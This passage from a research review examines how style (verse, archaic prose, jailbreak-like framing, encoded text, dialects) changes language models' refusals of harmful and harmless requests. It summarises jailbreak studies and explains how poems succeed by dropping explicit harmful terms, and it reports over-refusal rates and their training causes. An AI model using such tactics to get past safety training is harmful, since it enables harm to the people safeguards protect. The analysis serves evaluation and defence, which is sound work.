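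Researchers would need to test archaic requests without an added task and plain requests with one to separate these effects. The available comparisons are indirect. Attacks on Anthropic's models succeeded 5.24% of the time with the benchmark poems and 16.73% with the humanities rewrites. For OpenAI's models, the rates were 8.71% and about 42%. The two studies tested different sets of models, but the increases suggest that the analytical task contributes to the rewrites' success, at least in models that resist verse.

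### Vocabulary, length and form

Queiroz criticizes the poetry study for treating verse as a single property, without separating metre, rhyme, line breaks and figures of speech or controlling for difficult and novel wording. Queiroz also suggests that experimental prose, with broken syntax and no verse form, might work even better than verse. If this conjecture is right, verse is just one example of a broader weakness.

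Sorokoletova and colleagues used Qwen3-14B to investigate which features of verse matter. On nearly the same benchmark requests as the poetry study, attacks on the model succeeded 10.44% of the time in prose and 46.92% in verse. They then selected 30 pairs and changed one feature at a time, removing it from poems that had succeeded and adding it to prose requests that the model had refused.

No single poetic device was decisive, and removing or adding one changed the outcome in about 16% of cases on average. Removing rhyme led the model to refuse five of the 30 poems, while adding rhyme to the prose produced unsafe answers to seven of 30 requests. The researchers attributed all seven unsafe answers to vocabulary, because making the lines rhyme had replaced words that tend to trigger refusals.

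They therefore tested vocabulary directly. When they moved the explicitly harmful terms from the prose into the poems, the outcomes changed consistently. Swapping more neutral words had no such effect. They conclude that these jailbreaks combine irregular style with the removal of explicitly harmful terms, and that a prompt doesn't need to follow the rules of any literary form to work.

This is the best evidence so far that an unusual style can remove surface cues from harmful requests, as the common-cause argument requires. It also suggests that the style might not be necessary, because if the missing words explain most of the effect, a plain-prose paraphrase without them might work nearly as well as a poem. The evidence covers only 30 pairs and one model, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not change rhyme without also changing sound, syntax and word choice.

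If vocabulary is the main factor, rewriting harmless requests as verse could make a model refuse more or fewer of them, depending on whether the rewriting adds or removes alarming words.

Length is another confounder, since the poems were on average 3.3 times as long as the prose. Longer prompts might dilute a harmful phrase or distract the model from it. The experiment had no long prose requests to compare with the poems, so it cannot show how much of the effect comes from length.

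The rewriting may also have changed the content. DeepSeek-R1 was instructed to disguise the requests as well as put them in verse, so the poems do not isolate the effect of form. *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026) adds that a safety-trained model may refuse or distort a harmful request when asked to rephrase it. In the poetry study, the researchers discarded the fewer than 1% of poems that no longer fitted the original category of harm. That check would catch a question about weapons that had become one about privacy, but it could miss a detailed question about weapons that had become vague.

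The jailbreaks probably don't depend on an unusual style in the answer, though Wei and colleagues found that this could also weaken refusal. The poems did not ask for rhyming answers, so any effect of verse came mostly from its use in the request.

### What attention patterns show

Sorokoletova and colleagues also examined *attention* in Qwen3-14B. Attention weights are numbers that determine how much each earlier word influences the next one. The researchers recorded these weights while the model wrote the first 50 tokens (words or parts of words) of each answer. They reduced them to 72 numbers per prompt, which measured attention to different kinds of text, such as figurative language, technical terms and punctuation. They then trained probes, simple classifiers that try to predict some fact from a model's internal activity.

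A probe distinguished verse from prose with 98.5% accuracy. Separate probes predicted whether the model's answer would be unsafe with 65.8% accuracy for poems and 67.3% for prose, where guessing would give roughly 50%. The researchers conclude that the jailbreaks do not result from a failure to recognise poetry, and that the model processes verse in a distinctive way that is largely independent of how it detects harm.

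The first half of that conclusion is reasonable, though the probe's high accuracy is not very surprising. Punctuation and short grammatical words carried the most weight in the probe, and the punctuation category included line breaks, so the probe could have done well by detecting only the layout of a poem.

The second half goes beyond the evidence. Every prompt in the experiment was harmful, so no probe could test whether the model distinguished harmful requests from harmless ones. The safety probes predicted what the model would do, but they don't show whether it detected the harm in a poem and answered anyway or never detected it. The researchers also note that the relevant information may be in parts of the network other than attention.

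### Ordinary formats also raise attack success

Harmful requests can also succeed more often when written in familiar formats, so an unfamiliar style cannot fully explain why models fail. In *When Style Breaks Safety*, Xiao, Tonekaboni and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o to cut each of 2,134 harmful requests from seven benchmarks down to its core topic. "Create a list of healthy snacks", for example, would become "healthy snacks". The full requests had a higher attack success rate than the shortened ones in 32 of 36 models.

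This comparison changes more than the format. "Healthy snacks" is hardly a request, and a model might respond with a definition or a question. The full version gives the model a task, which may explain part of the difference.

In a smaller experiment, the researchers took 50 harmful topics and added an instruction to answer in one of six formats. The average attack success rate rose by 1.5 percentage points for lists, 3.5 for code, 5.1 for legal documents, 10.2 for poems, 13.4 for news stories and 28.7 for Shakespearean English. The Shakespearean instruction raised the rate in 31 of the 36 models.

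Here only the answer is in an unusual style. The request is in plain modern English and keeps its harmful words, so the loss of surface cues can't explain these increases. Competing objectives could explain them, because Shakespearean English is very different from the usual tone of a refusal. Asking for archaic prose and writing a request in archaic prose may therefore both cause jailbreaks, but for different reasons.

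Unfamiliarity does not easily explain these results. Lists and news stories are familiar to a language model, yet asking for them made harmful answers somewhat more common. Xiao and colleagues also found that phrases that raised attack success were more common in the Olmo models' public training data than phrases in requests that failed. Familiarity with a format seemed to make a model more likely to answer.

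In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 1,000 harmless examples in a particular format. After training on harmless requests for poems, the model became much more likely to answer harmful requests for poems. Training on lists had the same effect on requests for lists, and also made the model more likely to answer harmful requests for other formats. Rewording the request for a list did not remove the effect, which suggests that the model had learned something about lists in general, not merely a fixed phrase. The increase was smaller when the training data also included examples with no particular format.

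### Is "unfamiliar to safety training" a better account?

Mismatched generalization could still explain why a familiar format can be risky, because a format may be common in ordinary training and rare in safety training. A model that sees thousands of helpful lists but few refused requests for lists could learn to answer such requests. This is close to what Wei and colleagues originally argued, since they compared safety training with a model's other training.

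However, the reply changes the first premise of the common-cause argument. The premise now concerns how often the training data pair a style with refusals and with answers, rather than whether the style is unusual in everyday life. The analysis of the Olmo data does not test the revised premise directly, because it measured how common the phrases were in the data as a whole without counting refusals separately.

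The revised account also makes a different prediction about over-refusal. If a model has learned that requests for lists are usually fine, its threshold should shift towards answering, so that it refuses fewer requests for lists, both harmless and harmful. For a register that is rare in both kinds of training, such as archaic theology, the account makes no clear prediction about harmless requests. A lack of safety examples doesn't explain why a model would refuse more harmless requests in either case.

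### SafeStyle

Xiao and colleagues' remedy, *SafeStyle*, provides better evidence that safety coverage matters. It adds to the fine-tuning data 50 harmful requests with refusals, with the requests rewritten to match the format of the other examples. The researchers fine-tuned three models on 10,000 harmless examples in each format, adding no safety examples, ordinary ones or matching ones. The table shows how many percentage points each model's attack success rate changed after fine-tuning.

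| Format and model | No safety examples | Ordinary safety examples | Matching safety examples (SafeStyle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poem, Qwen2.5-3B | +29.1 | +8.0 | −5.2 |
| Poem, Llama-3.1-8B | +39.4 | +16.6 | −1.5 |
| Poem, Gemma-3-12B | +28.2 | +19.4 | −0.6 |
| Shakespearean English, Qwen2.5-3B | −6.0 | −13.7 | −50.5 |
| Shakespearean English, Llama-3.1-8B | +13.2 | −6.9 | −34.0 |
| Shakespearean English, Gemma-3-12B | +16.0 | +11.2 | −10.5 |

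Matching examples worked better in every row. With poems, they removed all of the harm done by fine-tuning, while ordinary safety examples removed only part of it. This supports the view that models are vulnerable in styles that their safety training covers poorly. The evidence is more direct than that from verse jailbreaks, because the researchers changed the safety data and observed the result.

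It is less clear whether the models learned to recognise harm in Shakespearean requests or simply to refuse such requests more often, because all 50 safety examples were harmful. A drop of 50.5 percentage points fits either possibility. The researchers did not measure false refusals. XSTest was one of their seven benchmarks, but they used only its harmful prompts, not the harmless ones that test for over-refusal.

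Their measure of usefulness gives a little indirect evidence about refusal. They asked each model everyday questions in the relevant format and had GPT-4o compare the answers with reference answers. A refusal would presumably lose that comparison. For Llama with poems, the win rate rose by 16.6 points with SafeStyle and 16.8 points with no safety examples, so there was no sign of widespread refusal.

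For Qwen and Shakespearean English, the win rate rose by 6.5 points with SafeStyle, compared with 12.2 without safety examples. The gain was similar with ordinary safety examples, at 6.7, so matching the style probably didn't cause the smaller gain. Everyday questions are easy to recognise as harmless, so a model could answer nearly all of them and still refuse many borderline ones.

### The missing harmless poems

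None of the experiments on verse, stories or archaic prose includes harmless requests rewritten in the same way, and no later study appears to have added matched harmless poems. This omission is common in research on disguised requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, checked 11 papers on attacks that transform a request, and only one reported how often models or judges flagged harmless content transformed in the same way.

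They then ran all four cells for encoded text, in which similar-looking characters replace some letters. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes. The table shows the results for four small open models, with d′ calculated from the refusal rates.

| Model | Harmful requests refused, plain and encoded | Harmless requests refused, plain and encoded | d′, plain and encoded |
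|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92%, 99% | 10%, 99% | 2.69, 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92%, 91% | 11%, 30% | 2.63, 1.87 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95%, 93% | 16%, 48% | 2.64, 1.53 |
| Mistral-7B | 38%, 91% | 1%, 63% | 2.02, 1.01 |

All four models refused more harmless requests and became worse at distinguishing them from harmful ones. Llama could no longer tell the two apart at all, even though its refusal rate for harmful requests made it look like the safest of the four. Mistral's d′ of 2.02 is imprecise because it depends on a single refusal among 100 harmless requests. The judge also counted a reply as a refusal if it only repeated the text or ignored the request, so some of the recorded refusals of harmless requests were failures to engage.

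This result shows that an unusual form can cause severe over-refusal, but it does not show over-refusal and answers to harmful requests rising together. Refusal of harmful requests rose sharply in Mistral and changed by only a few percentage points in the other models. The models became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones and refused more overall, whereas verse made most models more likely to answer harmful requests.

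The encoded prompts also included a notice that they contained encoded text. When Zhang, Xu and colleagues kept the notice but left the request in plain English, Llama's false refusal rate rose from 10% to 83%, while Qwen's rose only from 11% to 12%. The notice itself seems to have triggered Llama's refusals. A poem contains no such notice, so these results are a poor guide to how models would treat harmless verse.

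A fair test of verse would use harmful and harmless requests on the same topics, rewritten as poems of similar length. It would also need new, neutral rewriting instructions for both sets, because an instruction to disguise harm makes no sense for a harmless request. With those instructions, the attack success rate for the harmful poems might be lower than 43%.

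## Harmless requests that are refused

Some tests of over-refusal use harmless requests that contain alarming words. These tests provide little direct evidence about style, but they have produced the most detailed account of how false refusals arise. A few other studies use harmless requests in an unusual form, such as encoded text or prompts written like jailbreaks.

### Alarming words in harmless questions

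In *XSTest* (2023), Röttger, Kirk and colleagues wrote 250 harmless questions, 25 in each of ten types, that use similar words to harmful ones. Some use a word with two meanings, as in "Where can I buy a can of coke?", while others concern video games, historical events or the private details of fictional characters. The researchers also wrote 200 harmful contrasts by changing them as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" became "kill a person". Without the contrasts, a model that answered everything would get a perfect score.

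People read all the answers and separated full refusals from partial ones. The d′ values below use full refusals only.

| Model | Harmless, fully refused | Harmless, partly refused | Harmful, fully refused | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% | 2.9 |
| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% | 3.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% | 1.7 |
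| Mistral 7B with a safety system prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% | 2.5 |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% | 3.5 |

Removing Llama 2's system prompt cut full refusals of harmless questions by more than half and left d′ about the same, which looks like a threshold shift. Mistral's safety prompt increased both kinds of refusal but also improved discrimination. The values for Llama 2 and GPT-4 are rough because they depend on the one to five harmful questions that each model did not fully refuse.

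Röttger and colleagues attributed the false refusals to "lexical overfitting", in which a model follows a crude rule such as refusing whenever "killing" appears. They suspected that such words occurred mostly in harmful examples in Llama 2's safety data, but could not check because Meta had not published it.

With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in safe contexts. Some of its refusals show that it had understood the question. When asked about killing someone in a video game, it declined to give instructions "whether in a video game or in real life". When asked about killing time at an airport, it first declined to promote harmful activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. The alarming word still seems to have affected its decisions.

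Kim and Kim later tested the role of training by training several versions of a model, each with refusal statements tied to a different keyword. Each version then complied less often with harmless requests containing its own keyword, and about as often as before with other harmless requests. This is good evidence that refusal examples can turn a chosen word into a refusal trigger.

### False refusal rates in 2026

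Recent models rarely fail on XSTest. The table shows some of the rates Jordan measured in August 2026, which count only refusals that the models themselves wrote. JailbreakBench contains 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes.

| Model | XSTest, harmless | FalseReject, harmless | JailbreakBench, harmless | JailbreakBench, harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15.7% | 4.0% | 71.1% |
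| Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 45.2% | 9.0% | 95.9% |
| GPT-5.6 sol | 0.8% | 26.3% | 5.0% | 70.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 36.7% | 9.0% | 91.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 27.1% | 10.0% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 15.2% | 3.0% | 82.5% |

The low refusal rates on XSTest suggest that developers have largely fixed the simplest confusions between words. The low rates may also reflect training on similar questions, since at least one public safety dataset contains tens of thousands of harmless prompts modelled on XSTest's categories.

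On JailbreakBench, the three models that refused more than 90% of the harmful requests also refused the most harmless ones. Anthropic's input classifier blocked a further 4.0% of the harmless requests and 18.6% of the harmful ones sent to Opus 5, bringing the model's totals to 8% and 90%, close to those of the three models. Much of the difference between models on these plain requests could therefore come from different thresholds for refusing. On the hard part of OR-Bench, the classifier made about 74% of Opus 5's refusals.

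Jordan also took requests for something usable, such as instructions or code, that the models sometimes refused, and rewrote them to ask for an explanation of the same topic. In 263 of 265 cases, the model answered the new version on all four attempts, compared with about 29 expected if the rewriting had made no difference. A sensitive topic was therefore rarely enough to cause a refusal. The rewriting changed vocabulary as well as purpose, so particular words may also have had an effect, but the result suggests that these models respond to more than isolated keywords.

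### How training creates refusal triggers

*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi et al., 2026) examines how safety training causes false refusals. A harmful training example may consist mostly of harmless content. A request for help with a fake testimonial video, for example, includes the phrase "Can you help me" and the idea of making a video. A model that learns to refuse the whole request may also associate these harmless parts with refusal.

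Xue and colleagues gave harmful training requests to GPT-4o to isolate the harmless parts. It listed the harmless events in each request and wrote a version that kept them but removed the harm. If GPT-4o then declined to answer its own version, they repeated the process. For example, a request about breaking into a filing cabinet and stealing documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving documents "legally and securely". They call these versions refusal triggers, although each is a complete request and not a single cue.

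GPT-4o then reworded the triggers at three levels. Level 1 kept every object and action but allowed different words, level 2 could drop one object or action, and level 3 could drop any number.

The researchers fine-tuned models on harmful requests with refusals and harmless requests with answers, minimising a weighted sum of the errors on the two sets:

L = α × L(harmful) + (1 − α) × L(harmless)

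A higher α gives the refusals more weight. The table shows how often two models refused the triggers before and after training with α = 0.2. The models were Llama 2 and an "uncensored" Llama 3, a version that rarely refuses. Llama 2's training examples had a short compliant opening before each refusal, so that the model would learn to refuse even after starting to comply.

| Harmless request | Llama 3, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
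|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | 3.6%, 71.4% | 22.2%, 66.9% |
| Level 1 | 3.2%, 70.6% | 16.6%, 66.1% |
| Level 2 | 3.2%, 64.3% | 14.9%, 62.3% |
| Level 3 | 2.0%, 45.4% | 3.2%, 31.7% |

The models refused less often as the requests became less similar to the harmful training examples. Rewording at level 1 had almost no effect, so the models were not simply matching exact phrases. However, the level 1 version of the filing-cabinet request still contains "filing cabinet", "documents", "legally" and "securely". We therefore can't tell from this experiment whether the models responded to the topic or to its main words.

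Level 3 also makes requests vaguer. The filing-cabinet request became one about how to "safely obtain documents from an office environment". Even before the training, Llama 2 refused far fewer level 3 requests than original triggers, so some of the later drop probably came from vagueness. When α was 1, which gives harmless examples no weight, Llama 3 refused every original trigger and 96% of the level 3 requests, so similarity to the training data made little difference.

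### Similarity inside the model

A model represents each prompt as lists of numbers, called hidden states, at successive layers of its network. Xue and colleagues compared the hidden states of everyday requests from a collection called Koala with those of the triggers. They measured similarity by the angle between two prompts' hidden states at the last token, averaged over the layers from the 15th onward. For each Koala request, they found the 5, 10, 15 or 20 most similar triggers. For all four numbers of triggers, the requests Llama 2 refused were more similar to their nearest triggers than the requests it answered were.

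This is weaker evidence that triggers act as anchors for refusal than the researchers claim, because they measured the hidden states after training with α = 1, when the model refused about 95% of the triggers. The hidden state at the end of a prompt may already reflect a coming refusal, so two prompts that the model is about to refuse could look similar even if their content has little in common. Measuring similarity in the original model, before it learned these refusals, would avoid the problem.

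### Training the model to answer the triggers

As a remedy, the researchers paired the triggers with helpful answers and used these pairs as the harmless half of the training data. These 248 examples replaced about 22,000 ordinary instructions from the public Alpaca dataset. The results for the uncensored Llama 3 are below.

| Test | Before training | Trained with Alpaca | Trained with triggers |
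|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday requests refused (Koala) | 5.0% | 57.2% | 21.1% |
| Harmless requests refused (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| School maths problems refused (GSM8K) | 0% | 95.8% | 1.0% |
| Database tasks refused (SQL-1K) | 0.8% | 99.1% | 5.4% |
| Harmful requests answered (JailbreakBench) | 80% | 0% | 3% |
| Harmful requests answered (SORRY-Bench) | 85.7% | 1.4% | 8.0% |

Compared with training on Alpaca, training with the triggers greatly reduced false refusals but let through a few more harmful requests. On JailbreakBench, d′ was about 0.4 before training, 0.9 with Alpaca and 1.7 with the triggers, after correcting for rates of 0% and 100%. Training with the triggers therefore made the model better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, as well as moving its refusal threshold.

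The examples worked best when they were close to the harmful ones. Building them from level 2 or level 3 requests instead raised refusals of Koala requests from 21% to 55% and 60%, respectively, but lowered the attack success rate on SORRY-Bench from 8.0% to 3.5% and 4.2%.

Xue and colleagues write that their method reduces false refusals to below the original level, but their results show this in only two of 20 comparisons across models, training methods and tests. Their trained models also refused far more than ordinary released ones. Meta's own Llama-3.1-8B chat model refused 10% of JailbreakBench's harmless requests when Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested it in plain text, compared with 56% in Xue and colleagues' study after their method was applied. Xue and colleagues' study is therefore better evidence of how triggers can form than of how common they are in practice.

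Both error rates were measured by keyword matching. Röttger and colleagues found that this method counted a GPT-4 answer as a refusal because it began by saying sorry about the user's dead hamster. Such mistakes are unlikely to explain the difference between 96% and 1% on maths problems, where answers would rarely include an apology. They matter more for attack success, since a harmful answer that opens with an apology would count as a refusal, so the small difference between 1.4% and 8.0% is less certain.

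### Closeness and distance

On this account, a model refuses a harmless request because the request is similar to harmful ones in the safety data. Jailbreaks in verse seem to work for the opposite reason. Sorokoletova and colleagues concluded that the rewording moves harmful requests away from the explicit terms that a model learned to refuse.

Reliance on surface cues could still explain both errors, as in the weaker version of the common-cause argument. But it counts against the stronger version, because verse should usually make harmless requests less like the harmful examples too. Refusals fell when triggers were reworded, which fits that prediction, although the rewording was in plain prose. If models also refused harmless poems less often, the jailbreaks that Bisconti and colleagues measured would be part of a general shift towards answering, possibly with some loss of the ability to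 tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Refusing school maths

Closeness to harmful requests cannot explain all of Xue and colleagues' results. The Llama 3 model trained with Alpaca refused 96% of school maths problems, which have little in common with requests for help with theft or fraud, but only 57% of the everyday requests in Koala. With the same harmless data, Llama 2 refused 51% of the maths problems, an uncensored Qwen2.5 refused 30%, and Llama 3 refused 0% when the researchers used reinforcement learning instead of fine-tuning.

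The researchers suggest that technical tasks contain words such as "inject", "drop" and "execute", which are alarming in some contexts and routine in others. This could explain refusals of database tasks, but school maths has few such words.

A more plausible explanation is that the model learned to answer prompts resembling Alpaca's and to refuse everything else. Alpaca's instructions may differ from the harmful requests in length, format and topic, and a model could base its refusals on any of these differences. It might then refuse a maths problem because it looks unlike the harmless examples. The triggers share most of their content with the harmful requests, so the model has fewer differences to use apart from the harm itself. This would explain why training on the triggers nearly eliminated refusals of maths, although they were not maths problems. The researchers did not test this explanation.

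If this explanation is right, distance from the harmless training data can cause false refusals too. A model could refuse a poem about a harvest because it had never learned to answer requests written in verse. But such a model should also refuse harmful poems, and most of the models that Bisconti and colleagues tested became more likely to answer harmful requests when they were written as poems.

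### Harmless prompts written like jailbreaks

The clearest evidence that form can cause false refusals comes from WildJailbreak, a safety dataset described in *WILDTEAMING at Scale* (2024). The researchers collected about 105,000 examples of jailbreak tactics from real conversations with chatbots and grouped them into 5,700 clusters. The tactics varied in style, format, genre and supposed context. The researchers then had language models write or rewrite prompts to fill all four cells of a dataset:

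| | Plain | Written like a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful** | 50,050 prompts, with refusals | 82,728 prompts, with refusals |
| **Harmless** | 50,050 prompts, with answers | 78,706 prompts, with answers |

One harmless prompt in the last cell is a question about why left-handed people might face bias at work, but the imaginary scenario and coded terms around it make it look suspicious.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 300,000 general examples, with or without safety examples from different cells. They tested it on new harmful and harmless prompts written like jailbreaks, on XSTest, and on a separate set of human-written jailbreaks. The table shows five of the models.

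| Safety examples | Harmless jailbreak-like prompts refused | Harmful jailbreak-like prompts answered | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | Separate jailbreaks answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 71.0% | 8.4% | 66.0% |
| All four cells | 1.6% | 1.7% | 8.8% | 14.0% |
| Plain only, harmful and harmless | 1.2% | 57.5% | 6.4% | 43.7% |
| Jailbreak-like only, harmful and harmless | 2.8% | 2.5% | 6.8% | 16.0% |
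| Jailbreak-like only, harmful | 54.8% | 1.0% | 7.2% | 44.3% |

When the only safety examples were harmful jailbreak-like prompts, the model refused more than half of the harmless prompts in that form. Its false refusal rate was only 7.2% on XSTest, which is based on alarming words, so that test alone would not have revealed the problem.

The form became a trigger because of the training data. Every safety example written like a jailbreak was paired with a refusal, and probably few if any of the general examples had that form. The model could therefore give the right answer in training by recognising the form, without working out what the prompt asked for. Adding harmless prompts in the same form broke this correlation, so the model had to use something else to tell harmful prompts from harmless ones.

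Changes in d′, which measures how well the model's refusals separate harmful from harmless prompts, support this explanation. If every harmful prompt that the model didn't answer counts as a refusal, d′ for jailbreak-like prompts was about 1.9 with no safety examples and 2.2 with only the harmful jailbreak-like ones. Training on only those examples had therefore mostly lowered the threshold for refusing prompts of that form. With examples from all four cells, d′ was about 4.3. These values are approximate, partly because the test had only 250 harmless prompts.

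More surprisingly, the last column shows that leaving out the harmless examples also made the model worse at resisting the separate jailbreaks, which succeeded 44.3% of the time instead of 16.0%. The same thing happened when the training data included harmful prompts in both forms but no harmless examples. That model refused 54.4% of the harmless jailbreak-like prompts and answered 36.7% of the separate jailbreaks, compared with 1.6% and 14.0% for the model trained on all four cells.

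A model that relies on the form of its training examples would refuse harmless prompts that have that form and miss harmful ones that lack it. This supports a common cause better than the results for verse do. But leaving out the harmless examples probably also halved the safety data, which may account for some of the difference. The evidence comes from one small model. Its test prompts in the first two columns came from the same process as its training data, so the rates may be worse for other jailbreak-like prompts.

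Researchers still use WildJailbreak's harmless jailbreak-like prompts to test for over-refusal, as in *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (2026). The results also give a reason to test SafeStyle for over-refusal, since it too adds refusals in a particular style without adding harmless examples in that style, though it adds far fewer refusals.

### Harmless encoded text

Some of the few published false refusal rates for requests in an unusual form come from tests of encoded requests. Zhang, Xu and colleagues tested the similar-looking characters that led to severe over-refusal, and also the bold letters used in mathematical notation. Three of their four small models could read the bold letters, but the results for those three differed greatly.

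| Model | Harmful requests refused, plain and bold | Harmless requests refused, plain and bold | d′, plain and bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92%, 59% | 10%, 41% | 2.69, 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92%, 86% | 11%, 9% | 2.63, 2.42 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95%, 44% | 16%, 6% | 2.64, 1.40 |

Llama refused fewer harmful requests and more harmless ones, as the common-cause argument predicts. Tülu refused fewer requests of both kinds and was worse at telling them apart, while Qwen's behavior changed little. The effect therefore depends on the model as well as the form. It also depends on the encoding, since Llama had refused nearly everything written with the similar-looking characters.

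Llama's two errors might have separate causes. A notice announcing encoded text was enough to make Llama refuse most harmless requests in plain text, and the bold prompts came with an equivalent notice. In Tülu, adding a notice to plain requests raised false refusals from 16% to 46%, close to the 50% with encoded text. The notice may therefore have caused Llama's extra false refusals of bold text, while the unusual characters may have made it miss harmful requests.

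Many of the recorded refusals were irrelevant replies or repetitions of the request. Two annotators checked a sample of the encoded prompts, and one put 63% of the recorded refusals in those categories while the other put 49%.

In *Quad-State Safety Evaluation of Open-Weight Large Language Models on Non-Canonical Inputs*, Maddula (2026) gave five small models 300 harmful requests in plain text and six altered forms, and counted failures to understand separately from safe answers. Harmful answers fell from 22.9% in plain text to 0.1% in Base64, a standard computer encoding, but 65.6% of the Base64 replies were failures to understand. For example, Mistral 7B replied to an encoded request about ransomware with the opening lines of *Hamlet*. A study that did not count these failures separately could have recorded the drop as an improvement in safety. Because Maddula included no harmless requests,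 the results cannot show whether the models had trouble reading altered text or were reacting to harm.

Zhang, Xu and colleagues also followed Tülu 3 through three stages of its training, which included harmless examples intended to reduce over-refusal. Between the first stage and the last, false refusals fell from 45% to 16% in plain text and from 79% to 48% in text encoded with similar-looking characters. The improvement thus extended to encoded text, which the researchers had no reason to think the training targeted. Much of the change was probably a threshold shift, because d′, with the correction for extreme rates, stayed at about 2.7 in plain text and rose only from 1.4 to 1.6 in encoded text.

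In the one comparable study in the survey, a 2025 paper, Handa and colleagues made 50 harmful requests safe but kept their alarming words, then encoded them in five ways. In the worst case, which involved OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, 40% of the harmless requests were wrongly flagged as unsafe. Because the requests combined alarming words with an unusual form, this figure does not show how much each contributed.

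### No rates for harmless verse or archaic prose

No published study appears to report how often models refuse harmless requests written in verse or archaic prose. XSTest includes harmless figurative questions, but they use everyday phrases such as "killing time". Tests with encoded text are a poor substitute for tests of unusual style because the model must also decode the text.

If verse follows the same pattern as WildJailbreak's prompts, developers who respond to the poetry jailbreaks by adding only harmful poems to their safety data would risk training models to refuse requests just because they are in verse.

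## Dialects and languages, where both errors have been measured

Researchers have measured both errors for dialects and for languages other than English. Much of this work tests safety classifiers, and only some tests chat models. A model may also fail to understand a request when it is written in another language.

### African American English and toxicity labels

The earliest evidence concerns classifiers that detect hate speech. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that features of African American English, a dialect spoken by many Black Americans, correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets. Classifiers trained on these datasets were up to twice as likely to label a tweet offensive if it was in the dialect or its author identified as African American. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language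 Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) trained classifiers on five collections of tweets and found racial bias in all five.

Some of the bias came from the people who labelled the tweets. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when Sap and colleagues told them its likely dialect. The training data therefore often paired the dialect with the wrong label, so a classifier could learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of harm. The common-cause argument has to explain how an unusual style could make harmless text look harmful, and mislabelling is one explanation. Collecting more tweets in the dialect would not help if annotators labelled them the same way.

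### Image prompts in five dialects

Kim, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Not Safe for All*, tested filters for text-to-image generators on harmful and harmless prompts, both in their original wording and in dialect. They took 2,216 harmful prompts from a benchmark of risky image prompts and made 2,400 harmless ones from photo captions. GPT-5.4 rewrote every prompt in African American, Chicano, Singaporean, Indian and Jamaican English. The three text filters were NSFW-T, a small open classifier; LatentGuard, which compares a prompt with a list of harmful concepts; and OpenAI's moderation service.

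The paper reports how often each filter flagged the prompts, but it doesn't report d′. The last column below adds d′ for NSFW-T, calculated with the usual formula and with each flag counted as a refusal.

| Variety of English | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard American | 71.62% | 15.58% | 1.58 |
| African American | 88.09% | 32.37% | 1.64 |
| Chicano | 76.13% | 43.75% | 0.87 |
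| Singaporean | 74.06% | 21.29% | 1.44 |
| Indian | 69.41% | 15.70% | 1.51 |
| Jamaican | 73.24% | 8.04% | 2.02 |

With African American English, NSFW-T flagged far more harmful and harmless prompts, but separated the two about as well as before. This is equivalent to lowering its threshold by about 0.6 standard deviations. With Chicano English, the false alarm rate rose by 28 percentage points while the hit rate rose by less than 5, so the filter lost almost half of its discrimination. With Jamaican English, it raised fewer false alarms and missed fewer harmful prompts. The harmful and harmless prompts came from different sources, which may have made them easier to tell apart in every variety, so the differences between rows are more informative than the values.

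LatentGuard flagged more harmful prompts in four of the five dialects than in standard English. In African American English, it flagged 52%, compared with 37% in standard English. These extra flags were correct because the prompts were harmful, although Kim and colleagues call them over-flagging. The false alarm rate was also higher in African American English, at 8.1% compared with 3.8%, but d′ stayed at about 1.5, so this is another threshold shift.

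OpenAI's service missed more harmful prompts in dialect than in the standard language. It flagged 30.0% of harmful prompts in standard English, 26.9% in African American English and 25.4% in Jamaican English, and almost no harmless prompts in any variety. It also flagged fewer harmful prompts in Bavarian than in standard German (24.1% against 31.9%), and fewer in Egyptian than in standard Arabic (25.2% against 27.7%).

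The paper presents these results as a single "dialect penalty" with opposite effects in different filters. But the common-cause argument predicts both errors in the same system. None of the 15 combinations of filter and English dialect showed significant increases in both missed harmful prompts and flagged harmless ones. The most common pattern for NSFW-T and LatentGuard was to flag more of both kinds of prompt or fewer of both, and the direction depended on the dialect as well as the filter.

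The rewriting is a possible weakness because no native speakers wrote or checked the dialect prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro translated the prompts back into standard English, and an automatic judge rated 98.5% of these translations as keeping the original meaning. This result makes a large change in content unlikely, but it does not show that the prompts resemble what speakers of these dialects would write.

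It also doesn't separate a dialect's grammar from its vocabulary. NSFW-T gave a toxicity score of 0.05 to a harmless prompt about a boy doing a "dynamic jump trick" on a skateboard. In the African American English version, the trick became "sick", among other changes, and the score rose to 0.92. A single slang word might account for much of an increase like this, in which case the dialect would have added a surface cue.

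### The typo control

A filter might flag dialect only because it is unlike the text in its training data. To test this, Kim and colleagues added random spelling mistakes to the standard English prompts. They used CLIP, a model that relates text to images, to convert each prompt into a list of numbers and measure how far the dialect version was from the original. They then adjusted the number of mistakes until the misspelled version was equally far from the original. If distance alone explained the flagging, the mistakes and the dialect would have similar effects.

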